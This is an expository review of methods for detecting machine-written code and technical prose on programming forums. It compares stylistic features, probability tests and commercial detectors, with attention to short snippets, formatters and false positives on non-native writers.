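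Average line length influenced the classifier's predictions most, and GPT-4 wrote longer lines than people did. One human program that the classifier identified correctly had lines averaging about 14 characters, names averaging 2.7 characters, and no functions. A human program that it wrongly flagged had lines averaging 25 characters and a 13-line function. Both are contest programs, whose authors type quickly and don't expect to maintain the code. Long lines would be weaker evidence of machine authorship if the human code were written more carefully.

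According to *code_transformed* (2025), most models avoid single-letter variable names and names that end in a digit. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) compared several models on Java tasks and found that they differed in how often they wrote names like `total_price` instead of `totalPrice`, the Java convention.

Studies reach different findings about how much names contribute because they measure it differently. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) hid the names and literal values (numbers and strings written directly into the code) in several programming languages. Most of the difference between people and models disappeared, though a small structural difference remained in every language. Shi and colleagues found names among the token types that differed least, but they averaged over every occurrence of a name, and later uses of a name are easy to predict no matter who wrote it.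 The 2026 study measured how varied the names were across a whole body of code. The direction of the difference was not uniform in that study, since the naming in GPT's Python and Qwen's C was varied or wordy enough to make that code less predictable than people's.

Human naming is also changing. *code_transformed* found that single-letter and digit-suffixed names have become steadily rarer in Python code on GitHub, and that names like `total_price` have become more common in C and C++. Whatever the cause, both trends bring names closer to those that models write, so older human code is a poor guide to how people write now.

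### Comments

The evidence on comments is the most contradictory. At temperature 1.0, CodeLlama wrote many more comments than people did. Claude 3 Haiku also wrote more in a 2024 study by Rahman and colleagues. But in a 2026 revision of that study, which added GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS (an open-weight OpenAI model), three of the four models wrote fewer comments than people.

The revision reports each difference as Cliff's delta. This is the chance that a random machine-written function has a higher value for a feature than a random human one, minus the chance that it has a lower value. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to be higher, and 1 or −1 means they do not overlap. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC of (1 + |delta|) ÷ 2.

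| Feature of Python functions | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total lines | −0.69 | −0.21 | +0.21 | +0.41 |
| Blank lines | −0.42 | −0.11 | +0.38 | +0.36 |
| Comment lines | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.01 | +0.45 |
| Comments relative to code | −0.56 | −0.14 | −0.19 | +0.21 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.36 | −0.09 | +0.16 | +0.31 |

No feature differs between human and model code in the same direction for all four generators. The largest difference, in GPT-3.5's comment lines, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91 from that feature alone. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the best feature in the table is blank lines, with an AUROC of 0.69.

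The human functions averaged 9.57 comment lines each and GPT-3.5's averaged 1.22, but the gap is probably due more to how the comparison was made than to the model. The measuring tool counts documentation as comments, and CodeSearchNet pairs functions with their docstrings, so the human sample contains well-documented functions. GPT-3.5 received the docstring in its prompt, so its code did not need to repeat it. In *MultiAIGCD*, whose human code comes from people solving set problems, the median human solution had one comment line.

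The results for Claude 3 Haiku changed between versions of one study. In 2024 Rahman and colleagues gave it 20,000 docstrings and told it not to explain the code. Its functions had fewer lines of code than the human ones but were longer overall because of their comments and blank lines. A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.82 on functions and 0.66 on classes, which are larger units that bundle several functions with shared data. In the revision, the AUROC was 0.68 on functions and 0.83 on classes. One example from 2024 suggests that Claude can seem to comment heavily or lightly depending on whether researchers count docstrings. Its function had a docstring listing the arguments, return value and possible errors, then a comment above each of three statements.

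How much a model comments its code depends partly on the prompt. *Whodunit* found that GPT-4 wrote no comments when asked only for a program, but commented almost every line when asked for an explanation, so the study removed comments from both the human and GPT-4 code. *MultiAIGCD* told its models to leave comments out, so the lack of comments in its data doesn't reflect the models' habits.

Rahman and colleagues also simulated deleting the comments from machine code by setting comment counts to zero in the machine-written samples only. This made Claude Haiku 4.5's functions easier to detect, raising the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.99, because the human functions still had their docstrings and the absence of comments identified machine code almost perfectly. On a forum, where short human snippets seldom have a docstring, the same rule would wrongly flag many people. For GPT-OSS's classes, which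 had more comments than human classes, deletion hid the code's origin, and the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.49.

### Length and complexity

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code. It is one more than the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops. Studies that find model-written code shorter than human-written code usually find it less complex too.

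| Source | Generator | Machine code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | CodeLlama 7B | Shorter, with a smaller gap at the higher temperature |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2024 version | Claude 3 Haiku | Fewer lines of code, more lines in total |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2026 revision | GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku | Shorter |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2026 revision | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS | Longer |
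| *MultiAIGCD* | Several models, told to omit comments | Shorter |
| *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* | Models including GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek | About half as many lines per function |

Some of the differences come from the human code. Functions on GitHub accumulate special cases that aren't in their docstrings. In the 2024 example, the task was to convert text to a date with a time zone. The human function handled time-zone offsets in two formats, while Claude's assumed a single fixed date format. Claude's version is shorter because it does less, and Claude had no information about what the project needed.

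Comparisons also depend on whether a tool measures whole programs or individual functions. *Whodunit* shows two solutions to a contest problem about adding up the palindromic numbers in a range (numbers that read the same backwards). The human program has 7 lines and no functions. ChatGPT's has 13 lines, split into a function that tests one number, a function that adds up the range, and a main part. The human program has a cyclomatic complexity of 4 in one block, while ChatGPT's three parts have 1, 3 and 2, an average of 2. Splitting the work into small functions can therefore halve the average complexity even when the program is longer. This may explain some of the disagreement between the 2026 studies, one of which reports averages per function.

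The number of functions in a solution is not a reliable cue either. GPT-4 wrote more functions than people did on CodeChef, but in *MultiAIGCD* the human solutions were more likely to contain several functions. Many contest programmers start from a personal template of helper functions, which could explain the difference.

The model's training also matters. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) compared human code with that of a CodeLlama model adapted to write more secure code. Average complexity was 4.50 for people and 3.79 for the model. The model's code was shorter but had a higher Halstead volume, a measure that combines the total number of operators and operands with the number of distinct ones. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, by contrast, every model's code had a Halstead volume between a third and a half of that of the human code.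 Much of the belief that machine code is short and simple comes from GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. The longer functions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS suggest it is out of date for at least some newer chat models.

### Defensive checks and type annotations

CodeLlama more often wrote defensive checks, which test an input before using it, while people more often let the code fail and then handled the error. Shi and colleagues ranked the 50 most frequent tokens in CodeLlama's code and in human code. `raise`, which reports an error, and `isinstance`, which tests the type of a value, both rank between 11th and 20th in CodeLlama's code. In human code, `raise` ranks between 21st and 30th, and `isinstance` between 31st and 40th. `TypeError` and `ValueError`, the names of two common errors, appear only in CodeLlama's list. `try` and `except`, which handle an error after it happens,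 appear only in the human list.

This is only one model's habit. CodeLlama's 50 most frequent tokens also include `#include`, an instruction from the C language that does nothing in Python, probably because the model finished some functions and then continued with unrelated code until it reached the length limit. A chat model would normally stop, so some of the differences that Shi and colleagues measured would be absent from an answer on a forum.

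Type annotations state what kind of value a variable holds, as in `rows: list[str]`. They are a plausible cue because models often write in a textbook style, but the measurements above do not include a separate count of them. In the 2024 date example, Claude gave the types in the docstring and left the function's first line without annotations. Many companies and open-source projects require human programmers to use annotations, so their usefulness as a cue would depend on where the human code came from.

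### What a formatter removes

Two invented functions show how these features behave. Each adds up prices by item from rows such as `tea,2.50`. The first is in the style of someone typing quickly:

```python
def totals(rows):
  d={}
  for r in rows:
    if ',' not in r: continue
    k,v=r.split(',')
    if k not in d: d[k]=0
    d[k]+=float(v)

  return d
```

The second has the features that researchers most often attribute to models:

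```python
def sum_prices_by_item(rows: list[str]) -> dict[str, float]:
    # Add up the prices for each item
    totals = {}

    for row in rows:
        if "," not in row:
            raise ValueError("Each row needs an item and a price")
        item, price = row.split(",")
        totals[item] = totals.get(item, 0) + float(price)
    return totals
```

Both have ten lines. Black, a widely used Python formatter, leaves the second function exactly as it is. It turns the first into this:

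```python
def totals(rows):
    d = {}
    for r in rows:
        if "," not in r:
            continue
        k, v = r.split(",")
        if k not in d:
            d[k] = 0
        d[k] += float(v)

    return d
```

| Feature | First function | First, formatted | Second function, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 2 of 10 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Assignments with spaces around the sign | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
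| Average characters per non-blank line | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Average length of names | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Comment lines | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Type annotations | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The formatter removed the differences in blank lines and spacing. It barely changed line length, because the second function's long lines come mainly from its names, annotations and error message. It also did not change the structure. The first function still has a complexity of 4 and the second 3, and the first still skips a bad row, while the second raises an error.

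Formatting changed only the human code, because the model-style code already followed the conventions. As more people use formatters, a detector that relies on spacing would therefore wrongly flag more human code, while still detecting as much model code. DetectCodeGPT is probably the most vulnerable, since it flagged a neat human function. *Whodunit* suggests that a classifier with many features would be affected less, although that study removed two features from the data and did not run a formatter on the code.

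The features that remain after formatting are still easy to change. Anyone can delete a comment or ask a model for short names and no annotations. Shared structure is harder to disguise, but the structural differences in the table of four generators are mostly small.

### Why forum snippets give these features little to work with

Much of the code in answers is incomplete, unlike functions and contest programs. The code in the invented answer about duplicate names at the start was `unique = list(dict.fromkeys(names))` with a comment above it. It has no blank lines, functions, branches or checks. Its author chose only one name, `unique`, since `names` would have come from the question. The comment makes up half of the snippet, a proportion that would be extreme in any of the datasets above but means almost nothing in code this short.

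Ratios such as the share of blank lines distinguish human from machine code poorly when there are few lines to count. Suppose that 10 percent of the lines in human code and 20 percent in machine code are blank, and that each line is independent (a simplification). In five-line snippets, 59 percent of the human examples and 33 percent of the machine ones would have no blank lines, so finding none would less than double the odds of a human author. Over a hundred lines, the same rates would separate the groups fairly well.

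Detectors also depend on fewer kinds of evidence when code is short. In the 2026 revision, Rahman and colleagues calculated that comments accounted for 45 percent of the features' total contribution to predictions on functions and 25 percent on classes, averaged over the four generators. If the trend holds for even shorter code, classifiers for snippets would rely still more on comments, the cue that depends most on the prompt.

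Probability tests also struggle with short code. In *lessons on data quality* (2024), the software consultancy Scott Logic reports testing Binoculars, a detector that uses language models' probabilities. Human and machine code had similar average scores below 150 tokens, and the difference grew from about 200 tokens onward. Shi and colleagues got better results with at most 128 tokens, but their strongest results came from code generated at low temperature and scored by the same model that generated it, an advantage nobody has with a forum post.

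The asker also influences the style of both human and model answers. In the palindrome example, ChatGPT and the human programmer both used `l` and `r` for the ends of the range. An answer about a bug often repeats the asker's code with one line changed, so the names, indentation and most of the structure are the asker's, and a classifier that measures the whole snippet partly measures the question.

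*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) adapts stylistic features to short code for a shared competition on detecting machine-written code in seven programming languages. The system can parse incomplete snippets and divides most counts by the length of the code or the number of names. Its features include the share of verbs among the words in names, the share of comments that look like code, and whether the snippet forms a complete unit. Dividing by length makes short and long snippets comparable, but a three-line snippet still contains less evidence. StackPlagger, a classifier for Stack Overflow answers, also uses stylistic features like these.

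## Detectors built for prose, tried on code and technical answers

Companies and researchers built general-purpose detectors such as GPTZero mainly for essays, news and other ordinary prose. A programming answer contains code, and its prose is short and technical. The code causes more trouble than the prose, especially for detectors that rely on probabilities.

### Why probability tests weaken on code

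Suppose a Python program has defined a list called `prices` and a variable called `total`, and the next line adds up the list. The table shows that line beside a sentence describing it. The probabilities are invented, and each is the chance a language model gives a token after reading everything before it.

| Code token | Probability | Prose token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | 1/4 | The | 1/4 |
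| `price` | 1/2 | loop | 1/8 |
| `in` | 0.99 | adds | 1/8 |
| `prices` | 0.95 | each | 1/4 |
| `:` | 0.99 | price | 1/2 |
| `total` | 0.90 | to | 1/2 |
| `+=` | 0.95 | a | 1/4 |
| `price` | 0.97 | total | 1/2 |

The surprise of a token is −log₂ *p*, in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise and one with probability 1/8 has three. The line of code adds up to about 3.4 bits and the sentence to 15. Almost all the surprise in the code comes from `for` and the first `price`. The syntax requires `in` and the colon, and the earlier lines largely determine the rest. The second `price` is almost certain because a loop that names an item normally uses it. If the programmer had called the item `p`, the second `p` would have been just as predictable.

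Suppose a person wrote both the line of code and the sentence, and at each real choice picked a token half as probable under the model as the one in the table. The code has two such choices and the sentence has eight, so the person's code would have 2 more bits of surprise than the model's, and the person's prose 8 more. Averaged over eight tokens, the gap is 0.25 bits for code and 1 bit for prose. One odd variable name can outweigh the gap for code. If the model's line used a name with a probability of 1/16 instead of 1/2, it would gain 3 bits and look more human than the person's. On a forum, such a name may come from the question.

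Real code has the same pattern. Ye, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, measured the entropy of each token, which is the average surprise over all the tokens that could come next. More than 70 percent of code tokens had an entropy below 1, while the entropy of prose tokens varied much more. The AUROC of probability tests was around 32 percent lower on code than on prose.

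Prose can be as predictable as code. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) pairs a one-line C loop with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and argues that nobody can tell whether a person or a model wrote either one, because the first few tokens nearly determine the rest.

One remedy is to ignore predictable tokens. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that scoring only the least probable tokens improved three detectors on news, stories and Reddit posts. But *When Less is More* (2026) found that removing low-entropy tokens helps mainly with text from weaker models. For stronger models it brought little benefit, and averaging over fewer tokens made the score noisier. This noise would be worse for a three-line snippet, which has few tokens to begin with. The whitespace test of Shi and colleagues partly avoids the problem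 of predictable tokens by altering the spacing, which grammar mostly does not dictate.

Giving the scoring model the task also helps. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, the researchers had CodeLlama guess the task from the code, then measured the entropy of the code tokens given that guess. They tested this on MBPP, a collection of beginners' Python problems, with code from seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The average AUROC was 0.56 for an ordinary entropy test, 0.92 with one guessed task and 0.94 with four. Part of the gain may come from leaving comments out of the score. On Stack Overflow the question states the task, so there would be no need to guess it, but the snippets there are often less complete than MBPP solutions.

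### Six detectors on Stack Overflow answers and code

*Evaluating AIGC Detectors on Code Content*, a 2023 preprint, is the broadest early test of general-purpose detectors on programming content. The researchers built three sets of prose and three of code, each pairing human-written samples with versions from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

The largest prose sets came from Stack Overflow and CodeSearchNet. For Stack Overflow, the researchers took 115,000 questions from September 2021 to November 2022, used the top-voted answer to each as the human answer, and had ChatGPT write another. For CodeSearchNet, they compared people's descriptions of 126,000 functions with ChatGPT's. A smaller set paired Wikipedia passages with versions that ChatGPT had polished. The code sets contained functions that ChatGPT wrote from its own descriptions of CodeSearchNet functions, Java methods from the CONCODE collection,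 and solutions to programming problems from the APPS collection. The researchers deleted telltale sentences such as "As an AI language model" and, in the code sets, kept only the code.

They ran six detectors at the default cut-offs. Two were for general use: DetectGPT, a probability test, and RoBERTa-QA, a classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers to medical, legal, financial and other questions. OpenAI made two others, one for GPT-2 text and a newer one called AI Text Classifier. The last two, GPTZero and Writer, were commercial services.

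The detectors' average AUROC was 0.58 on the prose sets and 0.46 on the code sets. On average, they wrongly flagged 32 percent of human samples in both, but missed 44 percent of ChatGPT's prose and 66 percent of its code. Individual detectors differed widely, as the figures for two of the sets show.

| Detector | Stack Overflow answers: AUROC | Human flagged | ChatGPT missed | CodeSearchNet functions: AUROC | Human flagged | ChatGPT missed |
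|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 detector | 0.31 | 94% | 40% | 0.41 | 92% | 16% |
| DetectGPT | 0.40 | 6% | 34% | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-QA | 0.42 | 5% | 32% | 0.02 | 0% | 100% |
| GPTZero | 0.85 | 2% | 56% | 0.76 | 25% | 31% |
| Writer | 0.72 | 4% | 77% | 0.56 | 8% | 86% |
| AI Text Classifier | 0.95 | 63% | 1% | 0.56 | 68% | 29% |

Some of these AUROCs cannot be right. DetectGPT correctly classified 66 percent of ChatGPT's Stack Overflow answers and 94 percent of the human ones. So in at least 62 percent (0.66 × 0.94) of all pairs of one machine and one human answer, the machine answer scored above the cut-off and the human answer below it. The AUROC must therefore be at least 0.62, but the preprint gives 0.40. RoBERTa-QA has the same problem, with a minimum of 0.65 and a reported 0.42. DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.00 on code is also suspicious, because it means the detector ranked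 every human function above every machine one. The researchers may have computed these AUROCs from a different score than the one they used for the yes-or-no decisions.

Leaving out both detectors raises the averages to 0.68 on prose and 0.53 on code. The preprint's main conclusion still holds, and the gap between prose and code is slightly larger. However, the widely quoted 0.46 on code makes the detectors look worse than random guessing, when they were about as good.

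A detector that ranks answers well can also misclassify many of them if its cut-off is poor. OpenAI's AI Text Classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on Stack Overflow answers, yet at its default cut-off it flagged 63 percent of human answers. GPTZero flagged only 2 percent of human answers but missed more than half of ChatGPT's. If one answer in twenty came from a model, about 54 percent of the answers that GPTZero flagged would be machine-written.

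GPTZero's results on code depended heavily on the language and the source. On CodeSearchNet functions, its AUROC was 0.92 for Python and 0.90 for Java and JavaScript, but only 0.55 for PHP. On the Java methods from CONCODE, which are small like most forum snippets, it was 0.50. The researchers attribute that result to the methods' size, which left ChatGPT's versions very similar to people's.

### Fine-tuning, small edits and human judges

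Further training helped a great deal on material like the training data. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-QA on 100,000 pairs of Stack Overflow answers, which raised its AUROC on other Stack Overflow answers from the reported 0.42 to 0.99. It then flagged 2 percent of the human answers and missed 7 percent of ChatGPT's. On the polished Wikipedia text, which it had not been trained on, its AUROC was 0.76 and it flagged 53 percent of the human passages. A version trained on both code sets reached an AUROC of 0.98 on CONCODE and 0.94 on CodeSearchNet, but it flagged 35 percent of the human functions in CodeSearchNet. It flagged 60 percent of the human code in APPS, which was also not in its training data.

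The fine-tuned models mostly withstood minor changes. When the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced random characters in prose, the model missed 15 percent of ChatGPT's Stack Overflow answers, up from 2 percent. For code, they renamed a function or variable or added a statement, and the share of human CONCODE methods wrongly flagged rose from 12 to 22 percent. These edits are much lighter than those a person makes when adapting an answer.

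The preprint also reports a test of developers with at least five years' experience, of whom 50 were invited and 27 gave valid responses. Each judged 50 items, ten from each of the five programming sets, and chose "Human", "ChatGPT" or "Unclear" within 100 seconds. The group that first saw a labelled pair for each type of item judged 59.5 percent of items correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for the group without examples.

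| Items | Developers | AI Text Classifier | ChatGPT as judge | Model fine-tuned on prose | Model fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow answers | 68% | 60% | 38% | 100% | 70% |
| Descriptions of functions | 72% | 50% | 42% | 100% | 50% |
| CONCODE methods | 47% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| CodeSearchNet functions | 58% | 40% | 44% | 40% | 90% |
| APPS solutions | 52% | 60% | 64% | 40% | 60% |

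The developers' scores in the table average 59 percent, so they probably come from the group that saw examples. Across both groups, the developers were 47.1 percent accurate on code, which the researchers compare to guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, since a developer who answered "Unclear" presumably got no credit. The Stack Overflow items shown to the developers contained only prose, and the developers named repetitive or formulaic language as the strongest sign that a model wrote an answer. Each row covers ten items, so a single item changes a detector's score by ten points. The table is therefore better evidence of the gap between prose and code than of which of any two judges is better.

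Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented a much larger version of the preprint, *An Empirical Study to Evaluate AIGC Detectors on Code Content*, at a major software engineering conference. They tested thirteen detectors, six of them commercial, on 2.23 million samples, using GPT-3.5 and two open code models, WizardCoder and CodeLlama. They again found that detectors did worse on code than on prose and that fine-tuning helped mainly within the same domain. The averages of 0.46 and 0.58 come from the preprint, which tested six detectors. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, presented at another software engineering conference, also found that existing tools all performed poorly and did not generalize well enough for practical use.

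### Probability tests adapted to code

Later results on code are better, partly because researchers adapted the tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Codes*, made three changes to DetectGPT and called the result DetectGPT4Code. A code model rewrites whole lines instead of pairs of words. A small open model supplies the probabilities. And the score covers only the end of the program:

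score = log *p*(end | beginning) − mean of log *p*(end of altered copy | its beginning)

Yang and colleagues argue that the first tokens of a program are hard to predict and dominate the total score, while later tokens are better indicators because they follow from what came before. This is somewhat at odds with the advice to score only improbable tokens. Both approaches remove noise, but theirs drops hard-to-predict tokens, while the other drops predictable ones.

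They tested the method on code that three OpenAI models wrote in May and June 2023. The AUROCs in the table are averages over Python and Java contest problems and the hardest problems in APPS. The last column gives the recall when the detector is allowed to flag 10 percent of human programs as machine-written. DNA-GPT, one of the methods used for comparison, cuts a text short, has a model complete it, and compares the completions with the original.

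| Generator | GPTZero | DetectGPT | DNA-GPT | DetectGPT4Code | Recall of DetectGPT4Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 31% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 44% |

DetectGPT4Code clearly beat plain DetectGPT but only narrowly beat DNA-GPT on AUROC. Even its best recall, 56 percent at a 10 percent false positive rate, would be of little use on a forum. If one answer in twenty were machine-written, only about 23 percent of the answers it flagged would be machine-written.

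The "end" was the last tenth of the program for GPT-4 and the last hundredth for the other two models. The human solutions averaged 1,652 characters in the contest set and 470 in APPS, so a hundredth is roughly 17 characters and 5 characters respectively. Yang and colleagues compared the lengths by their detection results, so some of the gain may come from choosing a setting that suited these programs. Each set had fewer than 200 problems. A forum snippet would need a different setting, because a hundredth of one line is less than a character. Rahman and colleagues add that the evaluation relied mainly on competitive programming and did not cover newer models.

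In *Codetector*, Adham, Duwe and Hoos (2026) tested existing methods on a much wider range of code. They generated 113,776 samples with 17 models, most of them open, and ran five zero-shot tests without adapting them: log-likelihood, rank, entropy, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. They computed the probabilities with 16 of the models in turn. The newer methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.97 and averaged about 0.83.

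Stack Overflow supplied a large share of the data. Adham and colleagues took code from accepted or highly voted posts, half from 2015 and 2016 and half from August 2023 to April 2024. GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of what each snippet did, and the 17 models wrote code from those descriptions. The human set contained 3,400 snippets. They matched the human and model-written sets by programming language and length, and discarded samples shorter than eight tokens. They acknowledge that the later half may include model-written answers labelled as human.

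The test covered only code, so its results do not apply to the explanations that accompany the code. It also used descriptions in place of the actual questions, and a model that sees a full question might copy the asker's names and structure.

### Why the results disagree

The averages of 0.46 and 0.83 differ partly because they cover different detectors. The preprint's 0.46 covers all six it tested, including a GPT-2 detector that was already several years old and two detectors with impossible AUROCs. The 0.83 covers only the newer zero-shot methods. GPTZero's 0.92 on Python in the preprint is not far below the best result in *Codetector*.

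Detection performance also depends on access to the generator. Adham and colleagues got their best results when the same model wrote and scored the code, which is impossible for ChatGPT. DetectGPT4Code scored every program with a substitute model, and its AUROCs lie between those of the other two studies.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Models have often seen CodeSearchNet and APPS in training, so they may reproduce human solutions to those tasks, which makes generated and human code look alike. Adham and colleagues got higher AUROCs with new tasks and freshly written descriptions, by more than 40 points for some combinations. They think the new descriptions helped by encouraging the models to write original code. Age alone does not explain the gain, since Stack Overflow snippets from 2015 and 2023 gave similar results.

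Even apparently identical tests can give different results. Ye and colleagues and *Approximated Task Conditioning* both report results for the plain log-likelihood test on MBPP with CodeLlama as the scoring model. For the three generators that both studies used, the AUROC averaged 0.56 in Ye and colleagues' study and 0.74 in the other. Differences in prompts, model settings and the cleaning of the code could account for this, and any of them would be hard to control on a forum. On this evidence, probability tests can detect some model-written code, mainly in longer programs and with a scoring model close to the generator, but one figure can't be assumed to hold for snippets in general.

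### Commercial detectors on prose

Commercial prose detectors have improved far more. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them, along with an open classifier trained on GPT-2 text. The 1,992 human passages in the test all dated from before 2020 and came from news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, keeping its substance and structure but changing the wording.

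| Detector | Lowest and highest AUROC across genres and models |
|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Originality.ai | 0.984 to 1.000 |
| GPTZero | 0.960 to 1.000 |
| Open GPT-2 classifier | 0.396 to 0.785 |

Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives below 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. Its worst result, according to The Decoder, was missing 2 percent of the restaurant reviews Gemini wrote. The summary in BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that the open classifier wrongly flagged up to 78 percent of human text. Errors like these explain why early tests with open detectors had poor results.

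Unlike a probability test, Pangram is a neural classifier trained on human texts and closely matched machine versions of them, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). The training method finds examples that the classifier gets wrong and trains it on them, which reduces false positives. The paper also describes GPTZero as a trained classifier, although Epoch AI, a research group, says that GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies through a text.

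Later figures for Pangram are similar. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.04 percent for version 3.3. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that version 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. At a false positive rate of 0.04 percent, a detector that caught nearly all machine answers would have a precision of 99 percent even if only one answer in twenty were machine-written, and no code detector comes close to that.

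General models now do as well as detectors built for prose. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon identified the origin of prose with 98 to 99 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent for Pangram 4.1 on the same cases. Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, and Pangram cost $376.

### Technical prose without the code

These results would solve half of the problem if they carried over to the text of programming answers, but nobody appears to have published a test of Pangram on Stack Overflow prose with the code removed. None of the six genres in the Chicago study is technical. The best available evidence on Stack Overflow prose is still the 2023 preprint, which tested detectors that are now out of date.

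The closest recent test is on scientific writing. Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, taken from blogs, fiction and scientific papers on arXiv, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, only one of them scientific. Zero errors on 165 scientific passages is encouraging, but the true false-positive rate could still be almost 2 percent. At that rate, if one answer in twenty were machine-written and a detector caught them all, 72 percent of the answers it flagged would be machine-written.

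Epoch AI also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write new passages in the same three genres. With a plain prompt, the three detectors missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When the models first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, Pangram missed 10 percent of passages overall and 25 percent of the scientific ones. It missed 48 percent of Gemini's scientific passages. GPTZero missed 24 percent of the scientific passages, and Originality.ai missed 29 percent. Imitated styles are therefore harder to detect in technical writing, perhaps because its conventions limit everyone's style.

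Short length is another obstacle. Kharisma (2026) reports in *Pangram 4 review* that Pangram's documentation puts texts under 50 words out of scope, along with code, technical manuals and templated writing. The invented answer about duplicate names at the start has 44 words of prose. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram handled passages under 50 words surprisingly well, but those passages were not technical. They also found GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable at that length.

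Vocabulary could also affect scores. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that academic texts with longer and more academic words tended to score higher on both GPTZero and Pangram, with correlations of about 0.3. Texts with more numbers tended to score slightly lower. The detectors may respond to formal vocabulary, or models may just use more of it. An answer full of version numbers and function names might therefore score a little lower than an essay, whoever wrote it.

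Rewriting machine text to look human can also defeat detectors. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram withstood StealthGPT, a tool that does this. In the academic study, however, most of the high Pangram scores on AI versions disappeared after such rewriting. A vendor can retrain its detector against one tool, so success against that tool is weak evidence of how the detector will handle another.

### Second-language writers and other languages

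Many people who answer programming questions in English are not native speakers. In 2023 researchers reported that detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers' English much more often than native writers'. The likely cause is that learners' English has low perplexity. Later work, including *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), disputes that detectors in general have this bias.

A classifier that does not use perplexity avoids that mechanism, but it can still learn the bias if its human training texts come mostly from native speakers. Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, which suggests that earlier versions made too many of these errors. This is the company's own claim, published without figures that outsiders could use to compare groups of writers.

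GPTZero flagged only 2 percent of the human Stack Overflow answers in the 2023 preprint, although many of their writers were presumably not native speakers. But these were the top-voted answers, which other users may have edited, so the rate could be higher for a new contributor with weaker English.

Such contributors also have more reason to let a model correct or translate their answers. Jabarian and Imas note that an institution may want to treat a non-native speaker's draft rephrased by a model differently from text the model wrote alone. Detectors differ in how they classify edited text. Desai and colleagues count human text as AI prose after any pass through a model, even if it changes only about 2 percent of the words, while Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after the editing exceeds a threshold. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1's documentation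 puts AI translations out of scope. An answer written in Polish and translated by a model is therefore outside the detector's stated scope, whatever score it returns.

Detection is weaker in languages other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of the machine texts in a non-English benchmark, and an open detector caught 36 percent. Kharisma cites much better figures from Pangram itself, which says it misses 5.3 percent of machine text in Urdu, 3.2 percent in Persian and 0.3 percent in English. The benchmarks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap that large is a reason to rely on outside tests.

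Stack Overflow also has sites in Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Japanese. There appear to be no published tests of detectors on their answers. The prose in these answers mixes the local language with English terms and names from code, so results on ordinary Spanish or Russian text may not apply to it.

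## Classifiers trained on Stack Overflow answers

In the 2023 preprint, fine-tuning on Stack Overflow answers turned a poor general classifier into a good one, but only for GPT-3.5. Two later systems use the same kind of training material, with machine answers from newer OpenAI models released in 2024. SOGPTSpotter, by Ma and colleagues, uses answers from GPT-4 Turbo and reads the whole answer, prose and code together. *StackPlagger* (Swaraj, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses answers from GPT-4o mini and reads only the code.

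### A reference answer for every question

A moderator who suspects an answer was written by ChatGPT can ask ChatGPT the same question and compare the two answers. SOGPTSpotter automates this check. GPT-4 Turbo writes a reference answer to the question, and a neural network measures how similar the suspect answer is to it.

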